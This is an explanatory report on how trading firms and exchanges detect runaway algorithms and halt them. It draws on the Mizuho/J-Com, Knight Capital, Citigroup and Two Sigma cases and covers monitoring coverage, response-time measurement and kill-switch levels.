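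The Tokyo High Court ruled in July 2013 that the exchange's failure to suspend trading was gross negligence, but that the bug was not, because it was not easy to foresee or find. It held that the exchange had a duty, as well as a power, to suspend trading when the public interest and the protection of investors required it. In its view, staff could easily have recognised the abnormal situation soon after 9:33:30 and suspended trading by 9:35:00.

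The court attributed about 15 billion yen of Mizuho's loss to trades after 9:35. It held Mizuho 30% responsible because of the mistyped order and its weak checks, reducing the damages to about 10.5 billion yen. Lawyers' fees brought the award to 10.7 billion yen plus interest. The judgment became final in September 2015 when the Supreme Court rejected both sides' appeals, according to Mizuho Securities' *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc. (“TSE”)* (2015).

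Mizuho had argued that the exchange should have suspended trading earlier, at about 9:28, when staff found the order. The court disagreed because the staff reasonably expected a cancellation to work. Mizuho also argued for 9:29:26, when the exchange's system sent the contradictory message. But staff did not check those messages one by one, so the court did not accept that they could have known about the fault at that moment.

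Past experience supported the decision to wait at first. *株式等の売買発注管理に係る一斉点検等の結果について* (2006), a survey by Japan's Financial Services Agency, counted 14,318 mistaken orders at 222 brokers in 2005. Only one, presumably Mizuho's, lost more than 100 million yen. An exchange that suspended trading after every mistake would have done far more harm than good.

But waiting made less sense with every minute that the order stayed on the screen. Cancellations normally work quickly, so the delay was arguably evidence that something other than a typing mistake was wrong. By 9:31 the exchange had also told Mizuho about the problem twice. A time limit on waiting could have made a big difference, since Mizuho had sold 14,696 shares by 9:31:29 and almost 90,000 by 9:35.

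Legal scholars have criticised the judgments. Sumida finds it unclear why the breach began at exactly 9:35, and cites another commentator who calls the reasoning too abstract and arbitrary. Senzu (2013), in *証券取引所が取引参加者に対して負う責任*, discusses the 2009 District Court judgment, in which the court also dated the breach from 9:35 and assigned Mizuho 30% of the loss. He compares Mizuho to a homeowner who carelessly starts a fire and then complains that the firefighters were slow. He would have made Mizuho bear more of the loss, and doubts that anyone can identify exactly when a power to suspend trading becomes a duty.

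Senzu's point about timing is a good reason not to treat 9:35 as a standard for response times. The courts were deciding when the delay became gross negligence. A well-prepared team should be able to act long before that.

### Where each response broke down

The table covers the five links from detection to confirmation. It shows Mizuho and the exchange separately because each had its own way of stopping the sale.

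| Link | Knight | Mizuho | Tokyo Stock Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emails showed the error from 8:01. Senior staff saw the positions at the 9:30 open. | A colleague noticed within about a minute. | Staff noticed within about a minute. |
| Alarm reaches someone | Nobody acted on the emails, and the monitor sent no alerts. | The colleague who noticed could act at once. | The administration group knew within about two minutes. |
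| Decision | Staff tried to repair the router while it was trading. | Mizuho decided to cancel within 85 seconds. | The head of the group decided after more than nine minutes. |
| Halt sent | The orders stopped after about 45 minutes. | Mizuho sent the cancellation, but it had no effect. | The exchange never sent one. |
| Confirmation | The monitor's reports were late and inaccurate. | The exchange's system falsely reported a completed order. | The screen showed that the order was still there. |

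Better detection would have helped Knight before the market opened. After that, people at all three organisations could see that something was wrong, and their problems came after detection. Mizuho did well until it sent the cancellation. The exchange had good information throughout but did not make a decision.

Both cases also involved an accurate clue that nobody treated as an alarm. Knight's emails named the faulty function, and the message to Mizuho contained two details that could not both be true. A firm could still record both as successful notifications, because the software generated them on time and delivered them.

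Mizuho recovered from the false message fairly quickly because its staff could see the order still on the screen. By 9:30:49 they were asking their IT department why it was there. If they had relied only on the exchange's reply, they might have believed for longer that the sale was over.

### Three kinds of unclear authority

Halt authority requires both permission and working access, and either can be missing. A person who has both may still be waiting for someone else to act. These problems look alike from outside because trading continues while people watch, but they need different remedies.

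Knight comes closest to a case in which nobody had permission to stop trading. The SEC found that the firm had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it. The claim that nobody was allowed to stop it is an inference. Senior managers could presumably have ordered it, and the SEC does not describe anyone asking for permission and being refused. It also does not identify who finally stopped the orders, or how. It is safer to conclude that Knight had not told its staff that stopping the router was their job, or when to do it.

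The Tokyo exchange's rules named the executive officer who could approve a suspension, so it was clear who could stop trading. Its weakness was that nobody watching J-Com had that authority.

The documents show that in Tokyo, the exchange and Mizuho each waited for the other to act. The exchange's staff expected Mizuho to cancel the order, while Mizuho, after failing to cancel it, asked the exchange for help. Both understood that Mizuho could cancel its order and that the exchange could suspend trading, but the exchange held back because it thought Mizuho could still cancel. Something similar may have happened at Knight, where senior staff may have watched the positions grow and assumed that the technology team would deal with it. This is only a guess, because the SEC's findings do not cover what they assumed.

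Mizuho is also the clear example of a firm that had permission to cancel its own order but no working means of doing so, even though its staff entered the command correctly. There is no sign that the exchange had technical difficulty suspending trading. Knight must have had a means of stopping the router by the end of the 45 minutes, but the SEC's account does not establish whether staff could have used it at 9:31.

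If Knight had named one person to disconnect the router and told them when to do it, the loss might have been much smaller. Mizuho needed a second way to remove its order, or an exchange that would step in when the first way failed. Naming someone would not have helped Mizuho, because its staff already knew what to do and did it.

Some of the reforms in Japan were meant to prevent mistakes. The Japan Securities Dealers Association's *誤発注の再発防止に向けた適切な受発注管理のあり方等について* (2006) required brokers to set a hard limit on order size and a lower limit that only a manager could lift. Brokers also had to designate these managers, so it was clear who could let a large order through.

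After the J-Com case, the exchange changed who could stop trading. Sumida reports that under the new rules, the head of trading supervision can suspend trading in an emergency. If the exchange's own system is faulty, the head can also hold back the matching of orders without waiting for the broker's confirmation.

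## Is a qualified person on duty whenever the system trades?

Halt authority is of little use if the person who has it is asleep, at lunch or busy with something else. Qualified coverage measures how much of the time a firm avoids this:

qualified coverage = covered trading hours ÷ all trading hours

An hour of trading counts as covered only if someone on duty is competent on the system that is trading, has the authority to halt it and is free to attend to its alarms. The monitoring duty in RTS 6 in effect requires firms to cover 100% of trading hours, but they do not have to calculate the percentage.

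### Which hours count

A firm that calculates coverage from its roster will usually get 100%, because a roster lists who was supposed to be there. Suppose one person at a time watches the invented firm's strategies, and nobody takes over during a half-hour lunch each day. That leaves 125 hours a year uncovered, so actual coverage is 96.4%.

The answer also depends on how the firm counts its strategies. Suppose the person who works the last two hours of each day knows only seven of the firm's ten strategies. If the firm counts each strategy separately, 1,500 of its 35,000 strategy-hours a year are uncovered, and coverage is 95.7%. If it counts an hour as covered only when all ten strategies are, 500 of its 3,500 hours are uncovered, and coverage is 85.7%. Both figures are legitimate, but a firm could easily quote 95.7% to someone who assumes it means all ten strategies were covered for that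 share of the hours.

Each condition needs its own records:

| Condition | Records that support it | What the records can miss |
|---|---|---|
| On duty | Rosters, building entry records, logins | A person can be logged in and away from the desk. |
| Competent on this system | Training records, assessment results | The system may have changed since the training. |
| Halt authority | Access lists, results of access tests | A login on the list may have expired. |
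| Able to attend | Handover notes, other duties on that shift, logs of who acknowledged each alarm | People can acknowledge an alarm without understanding it. |

These records are most useful together, because a reviewer can look up who was logged in during any given hour and then check that person's assessments and access. If the roster names someone who had not passed an assessment on the strategy that was running, the hour doesn't count as covered. Handover notes should name the person who accepted responsibility, so that two people don't each assume the other is watching. They should also give the time, the open alerts and any unusual orders.

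### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 Citigroup Global Markets Limited (Citi), Citigroup's London-based broker, sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, even though it had assigned staff to watch its algorithms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) concentrates on that morning. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and the largest investment firms, also covers the previous four years and describes several earlier incidents.

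It was a bank holiday in Britain, but many European exchanges were open. A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index. To hedge part of the risk this created for Citi, a trader set out to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. One of the tools for building baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into Citi's order management system at 8:54.

The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

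The trader checked the total, but the field they looked at relied on a price feed that was also down, so the system used a price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks, and the trader overrode all the soft blocks at once. The most important warning, about the value of the whole basket, was at the bottom of the list and did not show the value because of the missing data. A final pop-up showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

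The orders went to CitiSmart, Citi's algorithmic trading system, which started selling in small pieces. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check a junior colleague's booking. The trader expected a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion but saw a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10:30, roughly 15 minutes after entering it.

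By then Citi had sold about 24 times as much as it intended, on exchanges in 13 countries. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. Citi lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

The official accounts give both $196 billion and $189 billion for the orders that got through, because the two figures refer to different points on the route. Hard blocks in the order management system stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion, and the remaining $196 billion went on to CitiSmart. CitiSmart rejected seven more orders, worth $7 billion, because of missing data and closed markets. Its algorithm received the other 284 orders, worth $189 billion. In its press release, the FCA adds the two sets of rejected orders and says that Citi's controls blocked $255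 billion.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citi's New York desk had been subject to one since 2013, and Citi added one for the London desk 11 days after the mistake. The missing block was a bigger failure than anything the monitoring staff did, but their job was to catch mistakes that get past the blocks.

### Two teams were watching

The Algorithmic Service Desk normally monitored the orders that Citi's own traders sent to CitiSmart, but it was on scheduled leave that morning. It handed this monitoring over to the Electronic Execution desk at 8:48, six minutes before the trader entered the basket.

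As the orders arrived, 284 alerts appeared on the monitoring screen within six seconds, one for each order. The screen showed that they all came from one desk and one trader. The covering desk did not pass on any of the alerts. When European markets fell, its staff phoned other trading desks at Citi and searched the newswires for the cause, while answering clients' questions. They found out that Citi was involved when a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the basket.

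A second team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, watched for disorderly trading in all asset types. CitiSmart had generated 234 alerts about orders it had suspended for sending too many messages, but the team's software filtered out 226 of them. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

A roster would show that morning as covered twice over, but under the three conditions the covering desk's hours probably wouldn't count. The desk mainly handled orders from outside clients and did not ordinarily monitor suspended orders from Citi's own desks, so it is doubtful that its staff were competent at this task. They also weren't free to attend to the alarms, because the mistake had moved the market and clients were calling the same staff who were supposed to find it.

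The cover arrangement was also vague. The FCA describes a "general understanding" that the Electronic Execution desk would take over whenever the usual team was away. The usual team was short-staffed, with one post empty for a year despite Citi's efforts to fill it.

It is better to calculate coverage separately for traders and for the independent monitoring staff that RTS 6 also requires. Citi could have argued that it had a qualified person on duty throughout, because the trader was at their desk, knew the system and could cancel the basket. But the trader had made the mistake, had then seen a number that seemed to confirm the order was right, and discovered the problem by chance while checking something else.

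The PRA believes that if the covering desk had passed on the 284 alerts, the trader could have cancelled the order immediately. Citi sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average, so even a slow phone call could have prevented a lot of the selling.

### Five days without cover

If the invented firm has no qualified person on duty for five of its 250 trading days, 70 of its 3,500 trading hours are uncovered and its coverage is 98%.

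The firm could reasonably treat this as a 2% chance that nobody is there when a fault begins only if the gaps fell at random. Staff tend to want the same days off, so all five gaps may fall on public holidays. If the firm trades on ten such holidays a year, its coverage on those days would then be only 50%.

A fault is also more harmful on a holiday, because an erroneous order of the same size moves the price further when there are fewer buyers and sellers. The PRA makes this point when it criticises Citi for having no hard block on large price moves. An algorithm that sets the size of its orders by the usual volume of trading, as Citi's did, could push the price down further by selling as if it were a normal day.

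The length of each gap matters too. The firm would have the same 98% coverage if its only qualified person left the desk for 17 minutes every day. A fault could then run for at most 17 minutes before the person returned, while on an uncovered holiday it could run for 14 hours. An annual percentage doesn't show this difference, so the firm should also report its longest gap and its coverage on holidays and at other times when markets are thin or volatile.

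The firm could also switch its strategies off on the five days. All of its remaining 3,430 trading hours would then be covered. It would lose five days of profit, perhaps on quiet days when there is little to earn, but a shutdown is much easier to verify than a promise that someone from another desk will watch the system.

### Long watches and too many alarms

People are bad at watching for rare events, as Norman Mackworth showed in an experiment published in 1948 that imitated a radar operator's work. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and had to respond when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

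A trading desk is less monotonous than Mackworth's dial, and software does much of the watching, so nobody should apply his percentages to it. His result is still a good reason not to assume that one person stays attentive through a 14-hour day. It doesn't explain why the covering desk at Citi missed the alerts, though, because that desk had taken over less than ten minutes earlier.

Alarm overload, in which people receive more alarms than they can usefully deal with, fits the Citi case better. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals. A 2015 study by Christopher Bonafide and colleagues analysed 210 hours of video from a children's hospital. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly after exposure to more of these alarms in the previous two hours. The researchers only observed the nurses, so part of the delay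 may have come from a heavy workload that also produced more alarms.

Traders at Citi had also seen warnings that didn't matter. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up about price limits and later told the firm that traders saw it frequently because of data problems. This time the fault was real, because a software update had wrongly applied limits to the trader's orders. The loss was minor. In its discussion of the 2022 incident, the law firm Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* suggests that a long list of warnings with a single button to dismiss them may have trained traders to ignore them. This seems likely, though the evidence is one trader's remark from 18 months earlier.

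Showing people fewer alarms can leave them unaware of most of a problem, as happened to Citi's second team, which had only eight of 234. Raising thresholds is also risky. Citi had a control that suspended an order if the share price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citi raised the threshold from 5% to 15% and did not review it for over two years. On the day of the mistake, the control suspended only eight orders.

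It would probably have been better to combine the 284 alerts into a single message that one trader was selling $189 billion of shares. Citi had also had some warning of this problem. In May 2018 an exchange rejected a client's matching orders to buy and sell 3.5 million shares because they were too large. The Electronic Execution desk worked through its alerts one by one, on a screen that neither ranked them by size nor linked related orders. It split up the purchase and sent most of it back to the exchange, but did not notice until after the market closed that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citi lost $2.7 million.

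ESMA recommends that traders should have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as entering the order again, and that repeated soft blocks should alert the monitoring staff. Such an alert would have warned Citi's staff before any order reached the market. Making the trader enter the order again might not have worked, since he or she could have typed 58 million into the wrong box again. Asking the trader to type the total value in dollars, and having the system compare it with its own figure, would have had a better chance.

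### When the alarm stays silent

People can also trust their alarms too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on what a computer reports instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested it in 1999 with students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, these students noticed it only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid.

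The students were novices with little at stake, and professionals who know how their software fails may do better. But the experiment is directly relevant to trading desks, because a qualified person who relies on alerts can be awake at the desk and not know that anything is wrong.

In May 2021, Citi's order router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share. Four months earlier, technology staff had switched off a check that duplicated one elsewhere, and because of a bug, this also disabled the control that stopped duplicate orders. The monitoring staff did not notice the problem because the disabled control produced no alerts. The exchange spotted it at 2:27 p.m. By the time Citi stopped the orders, at 2:45 p.m. at the latest, the router had generated 1,066,493 of them.

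Nobody would have found this gap by checking the roster or the training records. A simple precaution is to give monitoring staff a display that doesn't depend on alerts, such as one showing the number of orders each strategy is sending per second. They also need to know what rate is normal.

### Who counts as qualified?

The most formal qualification is US registration as a Securities Trader, which is required for people who lead or supervise work on trading algorithms. FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* limits this requirement to strategies in shares, preferred shares or convertible bonds.

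FINRA's *SEC Approves Rule to Require Registration of Associated Persons* explains that anyone responsible for monitoring or reviewing an algorithm's performance must also be registered, even if the firm bought the algorithm ready-made and never changed it. That includes overnight monitors with this responsibility, whose position is unclear from the wording of the rule. Junior developers generally don't have to register if someone else is responsible for their work.

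FINRA wants each firm to have at least one registered person who understands both the trading strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the algorithm complies with the rules. The exam tests much less than that. FINRA's *Series 57* describes a test of entry-level competence with 50 questions, 41 on trading and nine on record-keeping, trade reporting and settlement. Candidates must also pass a general exam on the securities industry. In a footnote to its notice, FINRA says that registration gives people a "basic level of familiarity" with their firm's regulatory obligations.

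An outsider can easily check registration, and it would be a bad sign if the person on duty lacked a required registration. But someone can pass the exam without ever having seen the firm's trading system. Registration also doesn't help a reviewer assess a futures desk, since the rule doesn't cover futures.

RTS 6 has no exam, but its requirements are closer to what a firm needs to know. Article 3 of the UK text requires skills that include technical knowledge of the firm's own systems and strategies and of how to monitor and test them. New employees may acquire these skills through training after they join, and the article sets no deadline. A firm could therefore put a trainee on the night shift and still say that it was following its training plan. A trainee's hours should count as coverage only after the trainee has passed an assessment.

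A useful assessment would be specific to each strategy. For the looping strategy, the invented firm could ask a member of staff what the strategy's normal order rate is, how to stop it without stopping the other nine, and what position the firm would be left with. The record should show who did the assessment, when, and on which version of the software. A certificate of attendance at a training course is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show what the person learned.

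Staff also need to know the firm's own rules. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders at Citi made about 985 changes to a limit in a system that quotes prices to clients, 31 of which raised the maximum value. The changes needed a committee's approval, but according to the PRA, the traders did not know this. They knew how to operate the control, so a test of that skill alone would not have revealed the problem.

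A software change can also make a qualified trader's knowledge out of date. This happened in the November 2020 incident, when nobody had told the trading desk about the update. Article 11 of RTS 6 requires firms to tell the traders in charge of an algorithm, and the compliance and risk functions, about any change to how their systems work. Article 5 requires a record of when each material change was made and who approved it.

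The invented firm can compare those dates with its assessment records. If it changes a strategy on 1 March and the only person on the late shift is not reassessed until 15 March, the late shifts in between should not count as covered for that strategy, unless the firm can show that the change did not affect how someone would recognise or stop a fault.

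## How fast does an alarm lead to action?

A qualified person at their desk still needs time to act, and the system keeps trading in the meantime. Response time covers this whole period, but an alarm console usually records only the time between an alert and the click that acknowledges it.

Suppose one of the invented firm's strategies goes wrong at exactly 10:00 and the halt takes effect 90 seconds later:

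| Event | Time | Seconds since the previous event | Log that supplies the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault begins | 10:00:00 | – | Order log (the first wrong order) |
| Detection: software raises an alert | 10:00:05 | 5 | Monitoring system's alert log |
| Acknowledgement: a person responds to the alert | 10:00:20 | 15 | Alarm console, phone or chat records |
| Decision: that person decides to halt | 10:01:10 | 50 | Recorded calls, chat messages, incident notes |
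| The halt is sent | 10:01:25 | 15 | Kill switch or gateway log |
| Confirmed effect: the last order is gone | 10:01:30 | 5 | Venue's cancellation messages, drop copy |

The acknowledgement took 15 seconds, which would look good in a report but was only a sixth of the total. The decision took more than half. A clear rule about when to halt might save this firm most of a minute, whereas a louder alarm would hardly help.

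The start and the decision are the hardest times to establish. Staff usually have to find the start afterwards, by searching the order log for the first order that a working system would not have sent, and they may disagree about when it was. Knight's response took about 45 minutes if counted from the market's open, but about two and a quarter hours if counted from the first warning email. A firm should choose one rule for setting the start time and record any earlier warnings separately.

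No machine records when a person decides, so the best substitute is the time of the first recorded instruction to halt. The firm could also design its console so that whoever acknowledges an alert must choose between halting, watching and passing the alert on. The console would log the choice and, if the person chose to watch, prompt them again after a set time.

The last open order may be off the market well before anyone at the firm knows it. The Chicago Fed found in 2012 that some exchanges sent drop copies almost instantly, while others took hours or waited until the end of the day. The firm should therefore record both when the halt took effect and when staff confirmed it. Article 17 of the European Commission's RTS 6 helps by requiring firms to compare their own logs with the venue's information, in real time if the venue supplies it in real time.

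### Clocks that agree

These times come from different machines, so the clocks have to agree. If the alarm console runs ten seconds slow, the firm will record the acknowledgement at 10:00:10 and report five seconds instead of 15. If it runs 20 seconds slow, the acknowledgement will appear to come before the alert.

The rules for order records are much stricter. FINRA's *Clock Synchronization* (2017) requires US brokers to keep the clocks that time electronic orders within 50 milliseconds of the official atomic clock. Clocks used only for manual order events may be off by up to a second. Brokers must synchronise their clocks before the market opens each day and keep a log of the results for five years.

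The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2025) replaced the EU's previous clock rules in March 2026. It allows high-frequency traders' clocks to be off by at most 100 microseconds. Firms must also be able to identify exactly where in their systems they apply a timestamp. The location matters because orders can queue inside a firm. If a log stamps orders when the algorithm creates them, it can show trading ending before the last order has left the firm.

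Both sets of rules apply to clocks that time reportable events, such as orders and trades. A phone recorder or chat system may fall outside them, even if it has the only record of when someone decided to halt. Accuracy to within a second is ample for timing people's responses. The firm can check for larger errors by sending a test alert through every system at a known time and comparing the recorded times.

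### What each second costs

The cost of a slow response depends on how fast the system trades and how far the price moves against the firm:

position = trading rate × response time

cost = position × adverse price move

If the faulty strategy buys $2 million of shares a second, it builds a $180 million position in 90 seconds. A 0.5% fall in the price then costs the firm $900,000.

The firm can also start with the most it is willing to lose and work out how long it has:

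time allowed = loss limit ÷ (trading rate × adverse price move)

With a loss limit of $250,000, this comes to 25 seconds. In the timeline above, the person on duty had acknowledged the alert only five seconds earlier and was still working out what was wrong. An automatic limit therefore has to act before the person does.

A $50 million position would use up the whole $250,000, so the automatic limit has to trigger earlier. If its halt also takes five seconds to work, the strategy will buy another $10 million in that time, so the firm should set the limit at $40 million or less.

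The limit should also count orders still waiting in the market. RTS 6 requires firms to include every order in their pre-trade limits as soon as they send it. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but the SEC found that these limits did not count outstanding orders.

A constant trading rate is a simplification. An algorithm may slow down when it runs out of sellers, or speed up if the fault spreads. The price move also varies, because a large order pushes the price. If the adverse move grew in proportion to the position and reached 0.5% after 90 seconds, doubling the response time to three minutes would quadruple the cost to $3.6 million, instead of doubling it to $1.8 million. Delays under 90 seconds would cost less than with a fixed price move, and the firm would have about 47 seconds before it lost $250,000.

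The firm should therefore try several assumptions, including a thin holiday market. RTS 6 similarly requires firms to adjust their market and credit risk limits as changes in price and liquidity alter the effect of their orders.

Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute during its 45-minute malfunction. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, slightly faster than in the example. At that rate, the account holding them would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second.

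If Knight had halted the router after five minutes, it would have built up about $740 million of unwanted positions, assuming the same average rate. Losing the same 7% on them would have cost about $50 million instead of more than $460 million. This estimate is rough because the rate probably changed when staff spread the fault to seven more servers, and the final loss depended partly on the prices Knight got when it disposed of the shares.

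The Senior Supervisors Group wants senior managers to understand how quickly positions can build up during the day. A table of the time allowed for each strategy would be a simple way to tell them.

### How to report the times

Response times tend to be skewed, with many short ones and a few extremely long ones. For example, clinical alarms in *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* had a median duration of eight seconds but a mean of 109, because a few were recorded as lasting several days.

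The researchers excluded durations over eight hours as unrealistic. That was reasonable for their purposes, but on a trading desk, an alarm that stays open that long may be one that nobody answered, so someone should check what happened before deleting the record.

The median response time describes an ordinary alarm. But under the exposure formula every extra second costs money, so a firm's total losses depend heavily on its slowest responses. The firm should report the median, a high percentile (such as the time within which staff handled 95% of alarms), and the longest response.

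Unanswered alarms have no response time, so they are easy to leave out of response-time figures. Suppose the invented firm has 20 serious alarms in a year and aims to acknowledge each within 60 seconds. Staff acknowledge 18 of them, after 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 28, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 52, 55 and 58 seconds. Nobody answers the other two, which are still open when the shift ends four hours later.

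| Measure | Only the 18 answered alarms | All 20 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 26.5 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Acknowledged within 60 seconds | 100% | 90% |
| Mean | 30 seconds | At least 24 minutes |
| Longest | 58 seconds | At least four hours |

Dropping two alarms gives the firm a perfect score despite a serious problem. The median barely changes when they are dropped, so a firm that reports only the median could hide the problem even with all 20 alarms in its data.

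Statisticians call the two missing times censored because they are known only to be longer than some figure. The firm should record them as "more than four hours" and count them as failures to meet the target. If an automatic limit stopped the fault in the meantime, the firm can record that too, but the alarm still counts as unanswered.

The firm should report nights and holidays separately. If four of the 20 alarms came on public holidays and both unanswered ones were among them, staff missed half of the holiday alarms and none of the others. Four alarms are too few for a reliable percentage, but two misses among them justify checking the holiday rota. A small sample can also make a firm look better than it is, because a firm that misses a tenth of its alarms on average has about a 12% chance of answering 20 in a row.

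Response times for serious and trivial alarms also need to be reported separately. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones. A quarter of the low-severity alarms took nearly 15 minutes or longer. Combining the two groups would make the response to serious alarms look slower than it was. On a trading desk, a combined average could instead make it look faster, if staff dismiss hundreds of trivial warnings within a second or two while a few serious ones wait.

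Staff may acknowledge an alarm quickly without acting on it. For alarms that called for a halt, the firm should report the time until the halt took effect. At Citigroup, the trader took about 15 minutes to cancel the mistaken basket, and the covering desk did not pass on any of its 284 alerts. A report on how quickly staff cleared alerts from the screen would not have shown the delay or the failure to pass on the alerts.

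Some faults never set off an alarm. When an exchange or client notices a fault first, the firm should include it in the response-time data and use its order log to work out when the fault started. Otherwise a firm with poor detection could report excellent response times.

### An alarm that took four years

Employees can also raise alarms, and firms can take years to act on them. In January 2025 the SEC settled charges against Two Sigma Investments and Two Sigma Advisers, two related firms that use computer models to invest clients' money. According to the SEC's order, employees had identified weaknesses in some of the models by March 2019, but Two Sigma did not address them until August 2023, almost four and a half years later.

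In the meantime, an employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led Two Sigma to make investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made. The firm repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and, without admitting or denying the findings, agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The penalties also settled a separate charge about whistleblower protection.

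The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that the developer, Jian Wu, manipulated the models to obtain millions of dollars in pay. The alleged manipulation began in November 2021, more than two and a half years after staff had identified the weaknesses. If Two Sigma had fixed the weaknesses within even two years, it might have prevented the alleged manipulation.

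The same five stages apply to this case, although it was very different from a runaway algorithm and did not require a kill switch within 90 seconds. Two Sigma's employees detected the problem early, but there was a delay before anyone took effective action. A log of software alerts would not have shown this delay.

A firm can measure slow escalation by keeping a register of known weaknesses. Each entry should show when someone raised the problem, who is responsible for fixing it, the deadline, and when the fix took effect. Like unanswered alarms, problems that are still open should be included in the figures. If a firm reports only the average time to fix problems it has already solved, a four-year-old problem won't appear until it is solved too.

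The Senior Supervisors Group recommends reporting near misses across the firm even when they cost nothing, and telling the board about those that point to critical weaknesses. It also says risk managers should be able to delay or decline an activity they consider too risky until senior management has considered it. A busy manager can leave a risky model trading for years, but if the model stays off until the manager decides, the people who want to use it will press for an answer.

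The same idea works over much shorter periods. If nobody acknowledges an alarm within 30 seconds, it could go to a second person, and if it is still unacknowledged after another 30 seconds, the system could halt the strategy automatically. This would cause some needless halts, so it suits strategies that the firm can stop without leaving half-finished trades.

### Are people too slow to matter?

If software has to act within the first 25 seconds, it's reasonable to ask whether the person adds much. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) gives an extreme example from 2003, when an employee of a US trading firm who had no involvement with algorithms switched one on and the firm became insolvent in 16 seconds. The details are difficult to check because the account comes from a remark by the head of the Eurex exchange at a 2007 conference, and the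 firm is unnamed.

If the story is right, human monitoring could not realistically have saved that firm. Even an alert at the EU's five-second limit would have left supervisors only 11 seconds to understand the problem and stop it. A firm cannot rely on its supervisors to protect it from faults this fast.

But many damaging faults last much longer. At Knight's average rate, the first 25 seconds would have accounted for less than 1% of its unwanted positions. In 2007 a Credit Suisse trader changed an algorithm's settings and set off a loop that sent 600,000 messages to the New York Stock Exchange in 20 minutes. If the messages came at a steady rate, someone who stopped the loop after two minutes would have prevented 90% of them.

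People are probably needed less often than these cases suggest, because faults that automatic limits stop in the first second rarely become public. But the cases are still good evidence that limits sometimes miss faults, and that the damage can then continue long enough for a person to prevent most of it.

How quickly people respond also matters after trading stops. The firm that failed in 16 seconds took another 47 minutes to realise what had happened and call its clearing bank, which hadn't known either. During that time, neither could make a sensible decision about the positions.

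The Chicago Fed recommends automatic controls at every step, with people overseeing them. This is better than relying on either alone, and the exposure formula can help a firm divide the work between them. Automatic controls can also give people more time to respond without stopping trading altogether. If a cap on the order rate slows the faulty strategy from $2 million to $200,000 a second, the time allowed rises from 25 seconds to more than four minutes.

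The firm should base that cap on its slow responses, because a cap based on the median would be too loose for half of its alarms. Suppose 95% of its halts take effect within three minutes. To limit the loss from a 0.5% price move to $250,000, the strategy must trade no more than about $278,000 a second. For the remaining 5%, including alarms that nobody answers, the firm still needs a hard limit on the total position.

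## Who can halt trading, and does the halt take effect?

Different people can halt trading at each level, from a single strategy to a whole trading venue. Every halt leaves something running, so the person on duty needs to know which one to use.

| Where | Who holds the control | What it stops | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The trader or a risk officer | One algorithm | Other strategies |
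| Desk | The desk head or a risk officer | Every strategy on the desk | Other desks, even if they trade the same shares |
| Firm gateway | Risk or technology staff | New orders that pass through it | Orders already in the market, and orders that take another route |
| Broker | The broker's risk staff | The client's orders through that broker | Orders through other brokers |
| Trading venue | The firm, its clearing firm or the venue | The firm's orders at that venue | Orders at other venues |
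| Lost connection | Nobody, because the venue's software reacts by itself | Waiting orders from that connection | Orders from other connections |

None of these halts closes the position that the firm has already built up.

FIA encourages firms to give each trading system a kill switch that both the trader and the person responsible for risk can operate. The switch can be separate from the trading application, which is sensible because a program stuck in a loop may not respond to its own stop button.

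Closing the firm's gateway to all messages can leave its waiting orders stuck in the market, because cancellations often leave by the same route as new orders. The gateway should block new orders and let cancellations through. FIA applies the same principle to message throttles, which cap how many messages a firm can send, and holds that a throttle should never reject a cancellation.

The European Commission's RTS 6 requires a broker that offers direct electronic access to be able to stop a client's orders and suspend the client's access. But if a client routes orders through the broker's systems and the link between them fails, the broker typically can't cancel those orders automatically. The client has to phone and ask, according to FIA.

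### Three levels at CME Group

CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* describes three levels of halt. The lowest is a session, which is roughly one connection for sending orders. The next is the trading firm, which includes all its sessions, and the highest is the clearing firm, which guarantees the trades of one or more trading firms. A halt at any level blocks new orders and cancels waiting ones for everything beneath it.

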